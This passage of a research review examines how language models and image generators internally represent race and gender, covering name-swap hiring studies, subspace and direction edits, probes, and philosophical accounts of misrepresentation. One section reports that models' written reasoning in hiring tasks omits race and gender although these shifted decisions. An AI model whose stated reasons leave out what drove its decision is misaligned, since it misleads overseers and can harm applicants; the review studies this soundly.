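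When Christian and Mazor told the models not to discriminate, the differences between groups mostly became smaller, but the average shift from the answers the models gave without the information grew to 2.48 and 4.85. Part of the shift may come from the wording, because the version without gender also replaced "he" and "she" with "they".

Both studies are evidence of influence. They do not show which internal states, if any, carry the influence from the name to the answer.

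### A race subspace in two small models

Nguyen and Tan looked for internal states that represent race in Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, which have about 2 and 3 billion weights. In their admissions task, the model received a university's name and an applicant's first name, grade average, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. In their hiring task, it received a job title and an applicant's first name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. Each first name suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. The researchers chose prompts for which the models treated the groups differently, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how common such bias is.

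To measure bias, the researchers combined the qualifications in each profile with each of four races. They counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then multiplied the standard deviation of the four decisions by 100. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions are the same, 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's average score in admissions was 13.54, so the decision varied with the name for between 27% and 31% of the profiles.

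They then used distributed alignment search to find a subspace where swapping two applicants' states had the same effect as swapping their names. This worked best at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. Interchange accuracy for admissions there rose from chance at the first layer to 85% at layer 10 of Gemma's 18 layers, and accuracy for hiring reached 84% at layer 12. At the end of the name, accuracy was at most 66%, perhaps because names of different lengths misalign the words of the two prompts. LLaMA's best accuracy was between 72% and 74%.

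To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan took the part of a model's internal state for each applicant that lies in this subspace and replaced it with the average over all races. The table gives the percentage of applicants the models accepted.

| Model and task | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 58 | 50 | 52 | 62 |
| after averaging | 5.75 | 60 | 63 | 62 | 58 |
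| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 64 | 62 | 62 | 70 |
| after averaging | 5.31 | 66 | 68 | 67 | 66 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 56 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| after averaging | 9.58 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 56 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 83 | 66 | 79 | 50 |
| after averaging | 37.84 | 20 | 69 | 55 | 85 |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, it increased the bias and reversed its direction. After averaging, every applicant has the same values in the subspace, so the remaining gap of 65 points between White and Asian applicants must come from outside it. The source could be the rest of the state or later layers that process the name again. In either case, the subspace found by the search did not contain all of LLaMA's information about race.

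The researchers also tried removing the subspace completely. This worked well for Gemma in admissions, where its bias score fell to 2.60 and it accepted between 61% and 65% of every group. When they removed 500 random dimensions instead, Gemma rejected everyone, so the subspace they had found was clearly different from a random one. In hiring, Gemma's bias score was 0 only because it rejected every applicant after either removal.

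### What a 500-dimensional subspace shows

Choosing a 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,048-dimensional states means setting 500 × 1,548 = 774,000 independent numbers, and the search had only 2,000 pairs of admissions profiles to learn from. It reached 85% on 4,860 other pairs, so it did not simply memorise the first 2,000, but all the pairs came from the same template.

Because the search only had to reproduce the effect of changing the name, the subspace may store anything about the name that affects the decision, including the gender or social class it suggests.

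The subspace may not store a fact about the applicant. Suppose the toy screener calculates the bonus for a name, 0.3 or 0, and keeps only that number. Exchanging the number between two applicants has the same effect as exchanging their names, but if two racial groups receive the same bonus, the number does not distinguish them. Gemma hired Black and Latino applicants at almost the same rate, so high interchange accuracy in hiring does not require a state that distinguishes these groups. A better test would exchange the subspace and then ask the model a different question, such as what language the applicant's family probably speaks.

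The name swaps therefore show that the name influences Gemma's output. The interventions are good evidence that Gemma uses information from the name at this point in the admissions task, but much weaker evidence that the subspace represents race.

### Two directions in larger models

Karvonen and Marks changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the gaps in interview rates were small, under 2 percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by asking for only the top 10% of candidates.

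Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

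They could edit the internal states of only the four open models, which have between 12 and 27 billion weights, because the other companies do not publish their models' weights. They applied their midpoint edit along one direction for race and one for gender, which they calculated from short scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study. In the realistic prompts, this reduced every gap to below 2.5 points and most to below 1 point. The formula they give edits both directions together, so a smaller race gap is not necessarily due to the race direction alone.

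The edit did little general damage in the short prompts, where it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic prompts, Gemma-2 27B accepted about 79% of candidates both before and after the edit, but Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't explain all of this increase. Closing an 11-point gap between two equally large groups can move the average by at most 5.5 points if their new common rate lies between the old ones, and closing a gender gap of the same size would add about another 5.5. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone.

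In another test, the researchers added a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The open models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The same edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the directions it used came from names. A college also suggests prestige and region, so the gap alone does not show that the models responded to race. Removing names and colleges would still leave other clues. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that demographic cues were recovered from the prose of résumés at an overall rate of 76%, when all the résumés listed the same languages.

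This is stronger evidence that models use their representations of gender or race than the subspace in Gemma 2B, because an edit to two directions is much less likely to succeed by accident than an edit to 500 dimensions. The results also hold across several models and prompts. They do not show where in the network the models use these representations, because the edit changed every layer and every position in the text at once.

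### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks derived directions from short invented scenarios and used them successfully on real résumés. Nguyen and Tan had much less success applying Gemma's subspace from the admissions task to three other settings.

In the first test, on hiring, averaging within the subspace lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. This is not clear evidence of transfer, because removing 500 random dimensions at the same layer also lowered the score, to 3.95. In the second test, the task was still admissions, but the prompt gave the profile as a bulleted list. The score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, mostly because the model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%.

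In the third setting, the prompt stated the applicant's race. The score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the *entire* state reduced it almost as much. In its original decisions, Gemma accepted only 19% of applicants described as White and between 57% and 71% of the others, although it had favoured White applicants when the prompt gave only their names.

Transfer sometimes worked better in reverse. A subspace from the bulleted lists reduced bias in ordinary prose from 10.94 to 6.44 and changed the acceptance rate by only 2 points. None of the transfers worked for LLaMA. Applying its admissions subspace to hiring made the model accept everyone.

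The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this disagreement:

- **The method of finding the direction.** An average difference over many varied scenarios tends to cancel the details of any one prompt. A search trained on decisions in one template can exploit those details.
- **The place of the edit.** Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the end of the prompt, where the model has already begun to combine the name with the qualifications. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and position, starting with the name itself.
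- **The size of the edit.** Changing 500 dimensions is more likely to disturb information about qualifications, especially in a small model that often rejects or accepts everyone after a change to its prompt or states.
- **The models.** Larger models may store race and gender in a more general form.

Neither study varied these factors separately. The first two seem the most likely explanations because they would make even a model with a very general race direction fail Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests. One could check this by calculating average differences for Gemma 2B and using them in the admissions and hiring prompts.

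The findings also disagree partly because the teams used different tests. An edit can reduce a gap just by disrupting the information about race, whereas an interchange has to replace it with another applicant's information in a form the model can use. Nguyen and Tan found that subspaces transferred worse on this stricter test. For example, interchanges using the hiring subspace almost never succeeded in admissions, although averaging within it still reduced the bias there. So the successful edits on résumés do not prove that a model stores race the same way in every prompt. The stored information may differ between prompts but still overlap enough for an edit to one direction to disrupt it.

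### Written reasoning that leaves out race and gender

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might hope to detect discrimination by reading it. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings with significant gaps. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the texts, and neither method found any mention of race or gender.

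The paper then examines Claude 4 Sonnet, whose training encourages more extensive reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than white and male candidates. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, the model received the same résumé from "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". Both times it noted the candidate's military background and the résumé's poor presentation, but it concluded that the experience outweighed these problems only for Williams.

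*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar omissions but also many exceptions. The team tested seven models with 1,336 résumés and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks. A language model proposed attributes that might matter and wrote versions of each résumé with and without them. The team counted an attribute as unmentioned if the tested model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found unmentioned preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women and for Black-sounding names. GPT-4.1, for instance, favoured Black-sounding names by about 3 points.

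In other cases the models cited the attribute too often to meet this standard. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in most of the tests of gender, and six of the seven models did so in one test of race. Even a statement that gender was "not a factor" counted as citing it, so not all of these cases are admissions of bias. But they show that models sometimes mention the attribute, which they never did in the earlier study.

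*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about gender bias more broadly. Three annotators read 257 passages of reasoning and found that biased answers often followed reasoning that contained no explicit bias and was sometimes logically correct.

Writing out its reasoning can change a model's decision. It removed the race gap that GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude had shown with Meta's company text, but a gap returned when the prompt also asked for only the best candidates. A model's written reasoning is part of its output and may not list everything the model used. The omissions show that an attribute can influence decisions without appearing in the stated reasons, but they don't show which internal states were involved or whether those states represent the attribute.

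In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found signs of race- and gender-related activity about 70% of the way through the layers while models were writing out their reasoning. They draw no firm conclusion because they tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

### Units for groups, countries and languages

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched for individual units that respond to race and ethnicity in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They first trained linear probes on the last layer's states, using sentences from real clinical notes and offensive statements about ethnic groups. The probes identified the right group 75% to 78% of the time for the offensive statements, at least 90% of the time for notes that stated the patient's race, and 76% to 82% of the time for notes that only mentioned a language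 or country.

Next they looked in the last four layers for units that push the state in the same direction as the probe, and checked which words each unit makes more likely. They found that race was spread over many units with narrower associations. One unit in Llama promoted Chinese surnames, another the names of Caribbean countries, and a third words for African people. The probe for White patients in notes without a stated race pointed towards words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in that dataset.

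To test whether the models use these units, Hu and colleagues asked them to guess from a language or country whether a patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama wrongly classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was to classify White patients as Black, which it did 16 times. The researchers then made the activations of the units for the wrong group strongly negative by multiplying positive ones by −5 and negative ones by 5, a much more drastic change than switching the units off.

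According to the abstract, substantial effects remained after such interventions. That was true for the units found through languages and countries. But changing the units found through explicit mentions of race eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. Qwen then gave the right answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 5, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

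These successes are less impressive than they look. All the patients in these errors were White, and there were only three possible answers, so an edit that merely stops Llama from producing the word "Asian" leaves it with a choice between White and Black. Since the units directly promote words like "Asian", the edit may have blocked that answer without changing what Llama had inferred about the patient.

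The measurements from Llama are also evidence that these units did not cause its errors. On the White patients whom Llama classified as Asian, the average activation of the "Asian" units was already negative, so they were making that answer less likely. Making the activations more negative corrected most of the errors, which shows that the units can change Llama's answer, but not that they caused the errors.

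The study gives good evidence that race can be decoded from these models, and some evidence that the models can use the units to name a race. A model asked for a patient's race is supposed to use information about race, and the study did not test whether the same units affect a diagnosis, a treatment or any other decision about a person.

### A direction for competence

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller looked for a state that follows competence, rather than race or gender, and measured whether race or gender changes it. They compared a model's average state for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with its average state for sentences by beginners. They used the difference between the two averages as a competence direction, and a state's projection onto it as a competence score.

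To check that the models use this direction, they steered three models along it while the models judged 111 résumés, each with four different names. These were the percentages of candidates the models hired:

| Model | Steered towards beginner | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

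The direction clearly can affect hiring. But the reported settings shift the model's internal state by at least five times the difference between expert and beginner sentences. Such a large shift makes it hard to tell whether the much smaller differences between real applicants matter. In Llama, the rejected candidates had slightly higher competence scores than the successful ones.

Fuentes and Mueller's evidence about race and gender is weaker than their abstract suggests. They write there that gender, race and socioeconomic status all influence the competence score, even where the models' outputs show no disparity. In their main experiment, they added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to questions about 20 occupations. They report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to the results. Stating a high or low income did have an effect, but it also appeared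 in the reading level of the models' answers, so a test of outputs could detect it.

The hiring experiment has the same problem. In the main text, the researchers conclude that internal signals differed between demographic groups although hiring rates did not. In the appendix, they report no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or competence scores, so the experiment does not establish a hidden racial or gender bias.

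With 111 résumés per group, most of the hiring rates in this experiment have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so it could easily miss gaps as large as those Gao and colleagues found. In Gemma-2-2B, the average competence score was 35.06 for men and 34.93 for women. That difference is more than half the difference between hired candidates (35.07) and rejected ones (34.84). In Gemma-2-9B, however, women had a slightly higher average than men.

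If a larger experiment found that women consistently received lower competence scores, it would show that gender influences a state that the model can use in hiring. That state would still represent competence rather than gender. The model might have a separate state that represents gender and affects the competence score, or its earlier layers might lower the score directly in response to certain names.

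## When the state is wrong, and states that set a feature of the output

States that represent gender, unlike states that merely correlate with it, can be wrong about a person, and this affects how researchers should search for them. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on interpretability and philosophy, considers a network that sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse. A researcher who looks for a state that is active exactly when horses are present will miss the state that represents horses, because that state is sometimes active for cows. Suppose a chatbot often mistakes men who sew for women. The direction that best predicts users' actual gender may not be the one the chatbot uses, and the one it uses may look like a mixture of gender and hobbies.

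### Whether a stereotype can be a mistake

The dialogue also contains an objection to calling a language model's states wrong. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, and by that standard a stereotype can be correct. If 88% of the pronouns after "The nurse said that" in the training text are "she" and the rest are "he", a model that gives "she" a probability of 88% has the lowest possible average loss, 0.53 bits. A model that gives each pronoun 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so training would push it towards the stereotype. We can still call the stereotyped state wrong, as we can call a sentence in an encyclopedia wrong, but we would be applying our own standard rather than the model's.

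A teleosemanticist might reply that a state can fail at its function on a particular occasion even if the model predicts well on average. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, notes that the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Protecting the eye is still its function. Likewise, if training kept a state because it helped the model predict text about women, the state fails at its function when the nurse is a man, even if no other state would have done better on average.

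This reply works only if the state is about the particular nurse. A state with the content "people usually call nurses 'she'" would still be true. Researchers could test for this by adding a sentence that identifies the nurse as a man, which should change a state about this nurse but not one about nurses in general.

A commenter on the dialogue prefers to call a state mistaken if it leads the system to make a wrong prediction, for example about what a flashlight will reveal about the animal in the dark. By this definition, when a nurse turns out to be male, a state that led the model to predict "she" with near certainty is mistaken, but a state that led it to give "she" 88% is not, because 88% leaves some probability for male nurses.

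Harding ties representation to a chosen task, so the stereotyped state may be right for predicting web text and wrong for advising a particular nurse. Whether the state is wrong then depends on the researcher's purpose. That seems acceptable in an audit, because an employer whose model gets an applicant's gender wrong can't excuse the error by showing that the model predicts web text well.

The objection is weakest when the text makes the user's gender or race clear. If a user has written that he is a man, a model that continues as if he were a woman also predicts badly.

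### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding's test uses an edit called *modify*, which moves a state towards any label the researcher chooses. Let *q* be the chosen probabilities, such as 100% "female". The edit *a* must bring the predictions of every successful and plausible probe *g* closer to *q*:

D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

As in Harding's test of use, the edit should leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding calls the edit *correct* when *q* is the truth about the input. A state misrepresents a property if correcting the state improves the output in an expected way. Researchers can approximate these edits by changing the state in small steps that reduce a probe's loss on the chosen label. Harding suggests adding a penalty for changing the other probes' predictions.

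In an invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits BERT's internal state until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the researcher is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

The same test applies to the doctor whose gender the sentence leaves open. Suppose the truth is 50% for each gender and a probe assigns 90% to "male". The divergence D is then 0.74 bits. An edit that lowers the probe's figure to 60% reduces D to 0.03 bits. If the state caused the model's biased answers, the model should now choose between the doctor and the patient in much the same way whether the pronoun is "he" or "she".

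Researchers should also use *modify* to make a correct state wrong, which should make the output worse. The toy screener shows why both edits are needed. Suppose *b* = −0.3 and an applicant from outside G has a name typical of G, so that h2 = 1. Moving h2 to 0 raises this applicant's score by 0.3. This improves the output if the task is to find good workers and members of G work as well as anyone else. The improvement comes from removing an unjustified penalty, so it does not show that h2 had misrepresented the applicant as a member of G. The same edit also improves the output for an actual member of G, even though it makes h2 wrong about that person's membership.

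Now suppose the task is to reproduce the decisions of recruiters who met every applicant and marked down members of G. The edit moves the outsider's score closer to the recruiters' decision and the member's score further away. This pattern is much better evidence that h2 represents membership and was wrong about the outsider.

### Users who state their group

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied what happens when chatbot users state their demographic group and then mention interests stereotypical of another group. They built 14,000 conversations from templates for three small models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user gave an introduction, in some conversations stating an age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and then asked for advice six times about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In one example, a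 man asks about clothing design.

The researchers tested what a model had inferred about gender by adding the words "I think the gender of this user is" and applying a linear probe to the resulting state. They had trained the probe only on introductions, including some without demographic information. They also measured which group the model assigned the highest probability as the next word, and asked it questions whose answers might reveal its assumptions.

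When users had not stated their race, stereotyped topics strongly affected the probe's predictions. In Gemma, the probe classified users as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics. In Llama, the figures were 0% and 24.6%.

Stating the user's group reduced this effect but did not always prevent it. The probe on Llama chose the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The probe on Gemma did worst with non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. For them, it chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. When the user asked directly (for example, "What is my gender?"), the models generally did not name the stereotyped group. But when the user asked for advice or a story, stereotypes of another gender raised the share of Gemma's answers mentioning that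 gender by 8 to 26 percentage points.

These are good candidates for misrepresentation because we know the truth from the user's own statement. To correct the states, Neplenbroek and colleagues added to them a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the model's most probable answer in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers.

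This resembles Harding's *correct* edit, but the evidence is weaker than her test requires. The researchers measured success by how readily the model named the group, and a strong enough edit makes a model name a group whether or not it is the right one. At the highest strengths, the answers consisted only of the group's name. It would be better to measure whether the user got better advice and to check that the edit left other properties unchanged.

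For users who had not stated their group, the researchers also tried to make the models neutral by using the probe's weights to push their internal states towards the probe's "no information" class. This generally failed, even though the probe could recognise introductions without demographic information. When asked for advice or a story, the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

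Hobbies and foods also give a model information about more than a person's group. *Reading Between the Prompts* used only such topics as cues, so its results may not hold for names or dialects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group change models' behaviour in different ways.

The probe is also hard to interpret because it reads the state after "I think the gender of this user is", when the model is about to write "male" or "female". The state could represent the user's gender or the next word.

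### Descriptive and directive content

Millikan explains this difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be an inventory of what somebody has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. If the inventory doesn't match what's in the bag, the list is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the shopper has bought the wrong things. The inventory's content is *descriptive*, meaning that it should match the world, while the shopping list's content is *directive*, meaning that the world should be made to match it.

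In Millikan's theory, a directive representation has the function of guiding its user to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation helps its user in the normal way only if it is accurate. Millikan calls representations that are both directive and descriptive "pushmi-pullyu representations". For example, when a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "here's food now" and "come here now and eat!"

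A state that makes a language model write "he" might describe someone's gender, direct what the model writes, or do both. If the model is inventing a story about a nurse, a state that sets the nurse's gender is directive, because there is no actual nurse who could make it false. If the model is summarising a real nurse's letter, a state that marks the writer as male can be false, and it can also direct the choice of pronoun. If that nurse is a woman and the summary calls her "he", the state is wrong as a description, even though the model wrote the pronoun the state directed.

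Changing the state and observing the pronoun doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because the pronoun should change in every case. It would help to test whether the state changes with new evidence about the nurse, and whether it affects anything besides wording, such as the model's advice.

Not every state that affects the output has directive content. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) gives the example of a nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract, and calls such a state a *trigger* because it causes a fixed behaviour without representing anything. A directive representation must be able to produce its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. By this standard, a state that only makes the word "he" more likely is a trigger. A state that keeps a character male throughout a story, through "he" in one sentence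 and "his father" or "the actor" in another, is a better candidate for a directive representation.

### Gender inside image generators

Image generators provide clearer cases of directive content, because the person in the picture usually doesn't exist until the generator produces it. *Diffusion models*, a common type, start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of a person", something other than the prompt has to determine whether the person looks like a man or a woman.

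*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers where this happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. The researchers generated images from prompts that left gender open, labeled the gender in each finished picture with a separate classifier, and trained linear probes to predict that label from the generator's states. The probes worked better after self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the image, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. The researchers suggest that self-attention makes random early details consistent, so that a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another become parts of the same person.

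They then steered the generator, choosing at random whether to push each batch of images towards "man" or "woman". Without steering, the gender imbalance was equivalent to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention layers reduced it to about 76 to 24, and steering after self-attention layers to about 56 to 44. The direction therefore predicts the gender in the picture, and moving the state along it can also change that gender. It also seems to meet Ward's condition, because each image starts from different noise and needs different changes to produce a man or a woman.

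Zaleska and colleagues also argue that the generator sets gender by a different mechanism when the prompt doesn't specify it. Their evidence is that a probe could tell whether a generated man came from the prompt "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a man" 62% of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 71%, and chance is 50%. But different prompts can leave traces in the states even if the same mechanism sets the gender. Directions from the two kinds of prompt also reduced the imbalance about equally well, which suggests that the mechanisms overlap.

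Other researchers found that the prompt matters even when it doesn't mention gender. *SCALEX* (2025) compared a generator's internal states for neutral descriptions of faces with its states for "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". The closer a description's state was to the one for a woman, the more of the resulting images a classifier labelled female. For video generators, *FAIRT2V* (2026) attributes gender bias mainly to the component that encodes the prompt, because the encodings of occupations already lean towards one gender. This is compatible with the findings about "a photo of a person", since that prompt names no occupation and the noise therefore has more influence on the gender of the person shown.

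A generator can also fail to carry out an instruction about gender. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators on prompts for men and women in 20 occupations. When the prompt stayed the same throughout, the requested gender appeared in at least 97% of images. When the researchers switched the prompt to the other gender after the early steps, the newly requested gender appeared in only 50% to 81% of images from three of the generators. An image that still shows a man after a switch to "woman" fails the new request but fulfils the earlier one, so the output can be wrong without any internal state having been false.

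Chakraborty and colleagues prevented most of these failures by averaging the generator's predictions for "man" and "woman" in the early steps, then using only the prediction for the requested gender. This produced the right gender in 95% to 100% of images. They varied the prompts rather than isolating a gender direction, so the experiment shows when the generators determine the person's gender but not which internal state represents it.

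### Pictures that leave gender open

A model that describes pictures has the opposite task, because its answer should match an existing picture. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small models that answer questions about images. The main test used generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations, with 60 pictures per occupation. When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When they asked the models to guess "male" or "female", most answers were "male", even for many occupations where most workers are women.

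| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The researchers converted the internal state for each image patch into a form they could compare with words such as "mother" and "father". They scored each patch by the balance of male and female words among the 20 nearest to it. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the states leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean weakened or reversed towards the final layers. The researchers conclude that the models encode a female association and suppress it before answering.

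The same paper also tests whether the middle-layer states affect the answer in one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Removing a gender direction from the image states at layer 16 lowered the share of "female" answers from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while firefighters stayed at 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 pictures. A separate test used three occupations for which the model usually answered "male". Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

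These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the middle-layer signal, but the evidence for suppression is weaker. The model writes its answer at a later position in the text, which has to collect information from the image patches before the last layer, so changes to the patches in the last layer come too late to affect the answer. Adding the female direction in late layers also left the answers unchanged, although Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that the addition was small relative to the activations, which are larger in those layers.

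The signal may also describe the scene rather than the person. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male lean, and the female lean for nurses was more than twice as large with pink scrubs as with blue ones. A state that means "this picture contains things people associate with women" could be right about a flower shop whatever the florist's gender, so a "male" answer would not contradict it.

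### An error, a guess or an instruction

When an image generator draws a man for "a photo of a person", the internal state that sets the gender is best understood as an instruction, because the picture is neither true nor false. A single picture of a man fits the request, but drawing a man nine times out of ten may be unfair.

When a photograph does not clearly show a real person, a model that has to name the person's gender can be wrong, but without good evidence its answer is a guess. Guesses are best judged over many cases. If the pictured hairdressers had the same gender balance as American hairdressers, always answering "male" would be right only 8% of the time. All four models answered "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, so they were not simply following workforce statistics.

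A false answer of "male" still does not prove that an internal state misrepresented the person as male. The model may have no such state and answer "male" whenever nothing indicates a woman. The results from Qwen2-VL-7B fit this explanation, because removing the gender direction produced more "male" answers. An answer can also make a slight preference look stronger than it is. If a model assigns a probability of 52% to "male" and 48% to "female", and the software always picks the more likely word, the answer will be "male" every time.

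An auditor can investigate this with Harding's *correct* edit, by moving the state to a point where probes give each gender a 50% probability and then checking the probabilities of both answers. If these become nearly equal, the original state was probably too one-sided. If "male" remains much more likely, the default probably comes from a later part of the model or from information that the probes missed.

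## Whether the state stands for race or for something correlated with it

Suppose an auditor finds a direction in a hiring model that separates applicants called Lakesha from applicants called Connor. The direction might represent race, but the two names may also suggest different social classes, regions and generations, and the direction could separate them only because the names are different words. When the known facts about a state fit several contents equally well, philosophers call its content *indeterminate*.

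An employer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether the direction stands for race or for a kind of name. If it stands for a kind of name, deleting names from résumés will stop it from affecting decisions. If it stands for race, the model may still infer an applicant's race from their college, clubs or writing style.

### What a name swap leaves open

A name swap changes everything that a name suggests at the same time. Imagine that h2 in the toy screener is a mixture:

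h2 = α·r + β·c + γ·n

Here *r* is 1 if the résumé suggests that the applicant belongs to G, *c* is 1 if it suggests a working-class background, and *n* is 1 if the name is typical of G. Suppose "Lakesha" makes all three equal to 1 and "Connor" makes all three 0. If swapping the names raises h2 from 0 to 1, the auditor learns only that α + β + γ = 1. This is true whether the state depends on race alone, on the name alone, or equally on race, class and name. Testing more pairs of the same two kinds of name would give the same equation.

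A name swap is still a good test of influence. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* presents a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues, using names as a proxy for gender. A model is free of proxy discrimination based on names if, for any two names p and p′,

Pr(Ŷ | do(name = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(name = p′))

Ŷ is the model's output, and "do" means setting the name by hand and leaving everything else alone. A name-swap test checks this equation directly. The equation has no term for internal states, so a model can violate it whatever its states stand for.

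Measuring correlations more precisely would not settle what a state represents. A state that correlates with an applicant's race also correlates with the parents' choice of name, the name on the page and the word pieces the network receives. Philosophers call the problem of deciding which link in such a chain the state represents the *distality problem*. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory of content has to solve this problem and the disjunction problem together, which they call "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on probabilities and causes.

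### Inputs that separate the candidates

Researchers can better distinguish the hypotheses by using résumés that don't combine race, class and kind of name in the usual ways. The table gives the value of h2 that each hypothesis predicts, assuming "Lakesha" on its own suggests a working-class Black applicant and "Connor" a middle-class white one.

| Résumé | h2 stands for race | h2 stands for kind of name | h2 stands for class |
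|---|---|---|---|
| Lakesha | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connor, who belongs to an association of Black engineers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lakesha, who mentions that she is white | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lakesha, whose parents are surgeons | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Connor, whose parents are cleaners | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Values in between would suggest a mixture. Researchers could test for region in the same way, by adding a place of birth.

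Most language models process text from left to right, so the state at the name cannot reflect anything that comes later. If Lakesha mentions being white in the last paragraph, a researcher who measures at the name will get 1 whichever hypothesis is true. The researcher should measure at the end of the résumé or put the statement before the name.

A related experiment tests whether a direction learned from one kind of cue works on another. Karvonen and Marks edited the model's states using directions learned from names, and this also reduced the gap between résumés listing different colleges. That is evidence that the directions concern more than names. A more direct test would remove the names, match the colleges for prestige, cost and location, and measure how far each résumé's state lies along the direction.

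Explicit statements of race avoid some of these problems, but they put words such as "Black" in the text, so a state that only tracks those words would pass the test. The best evidence that a direction stands for race would be that it responds in the same way to names, colleges and statements, which share few words, and does not respond to class or region when race is held fixed.

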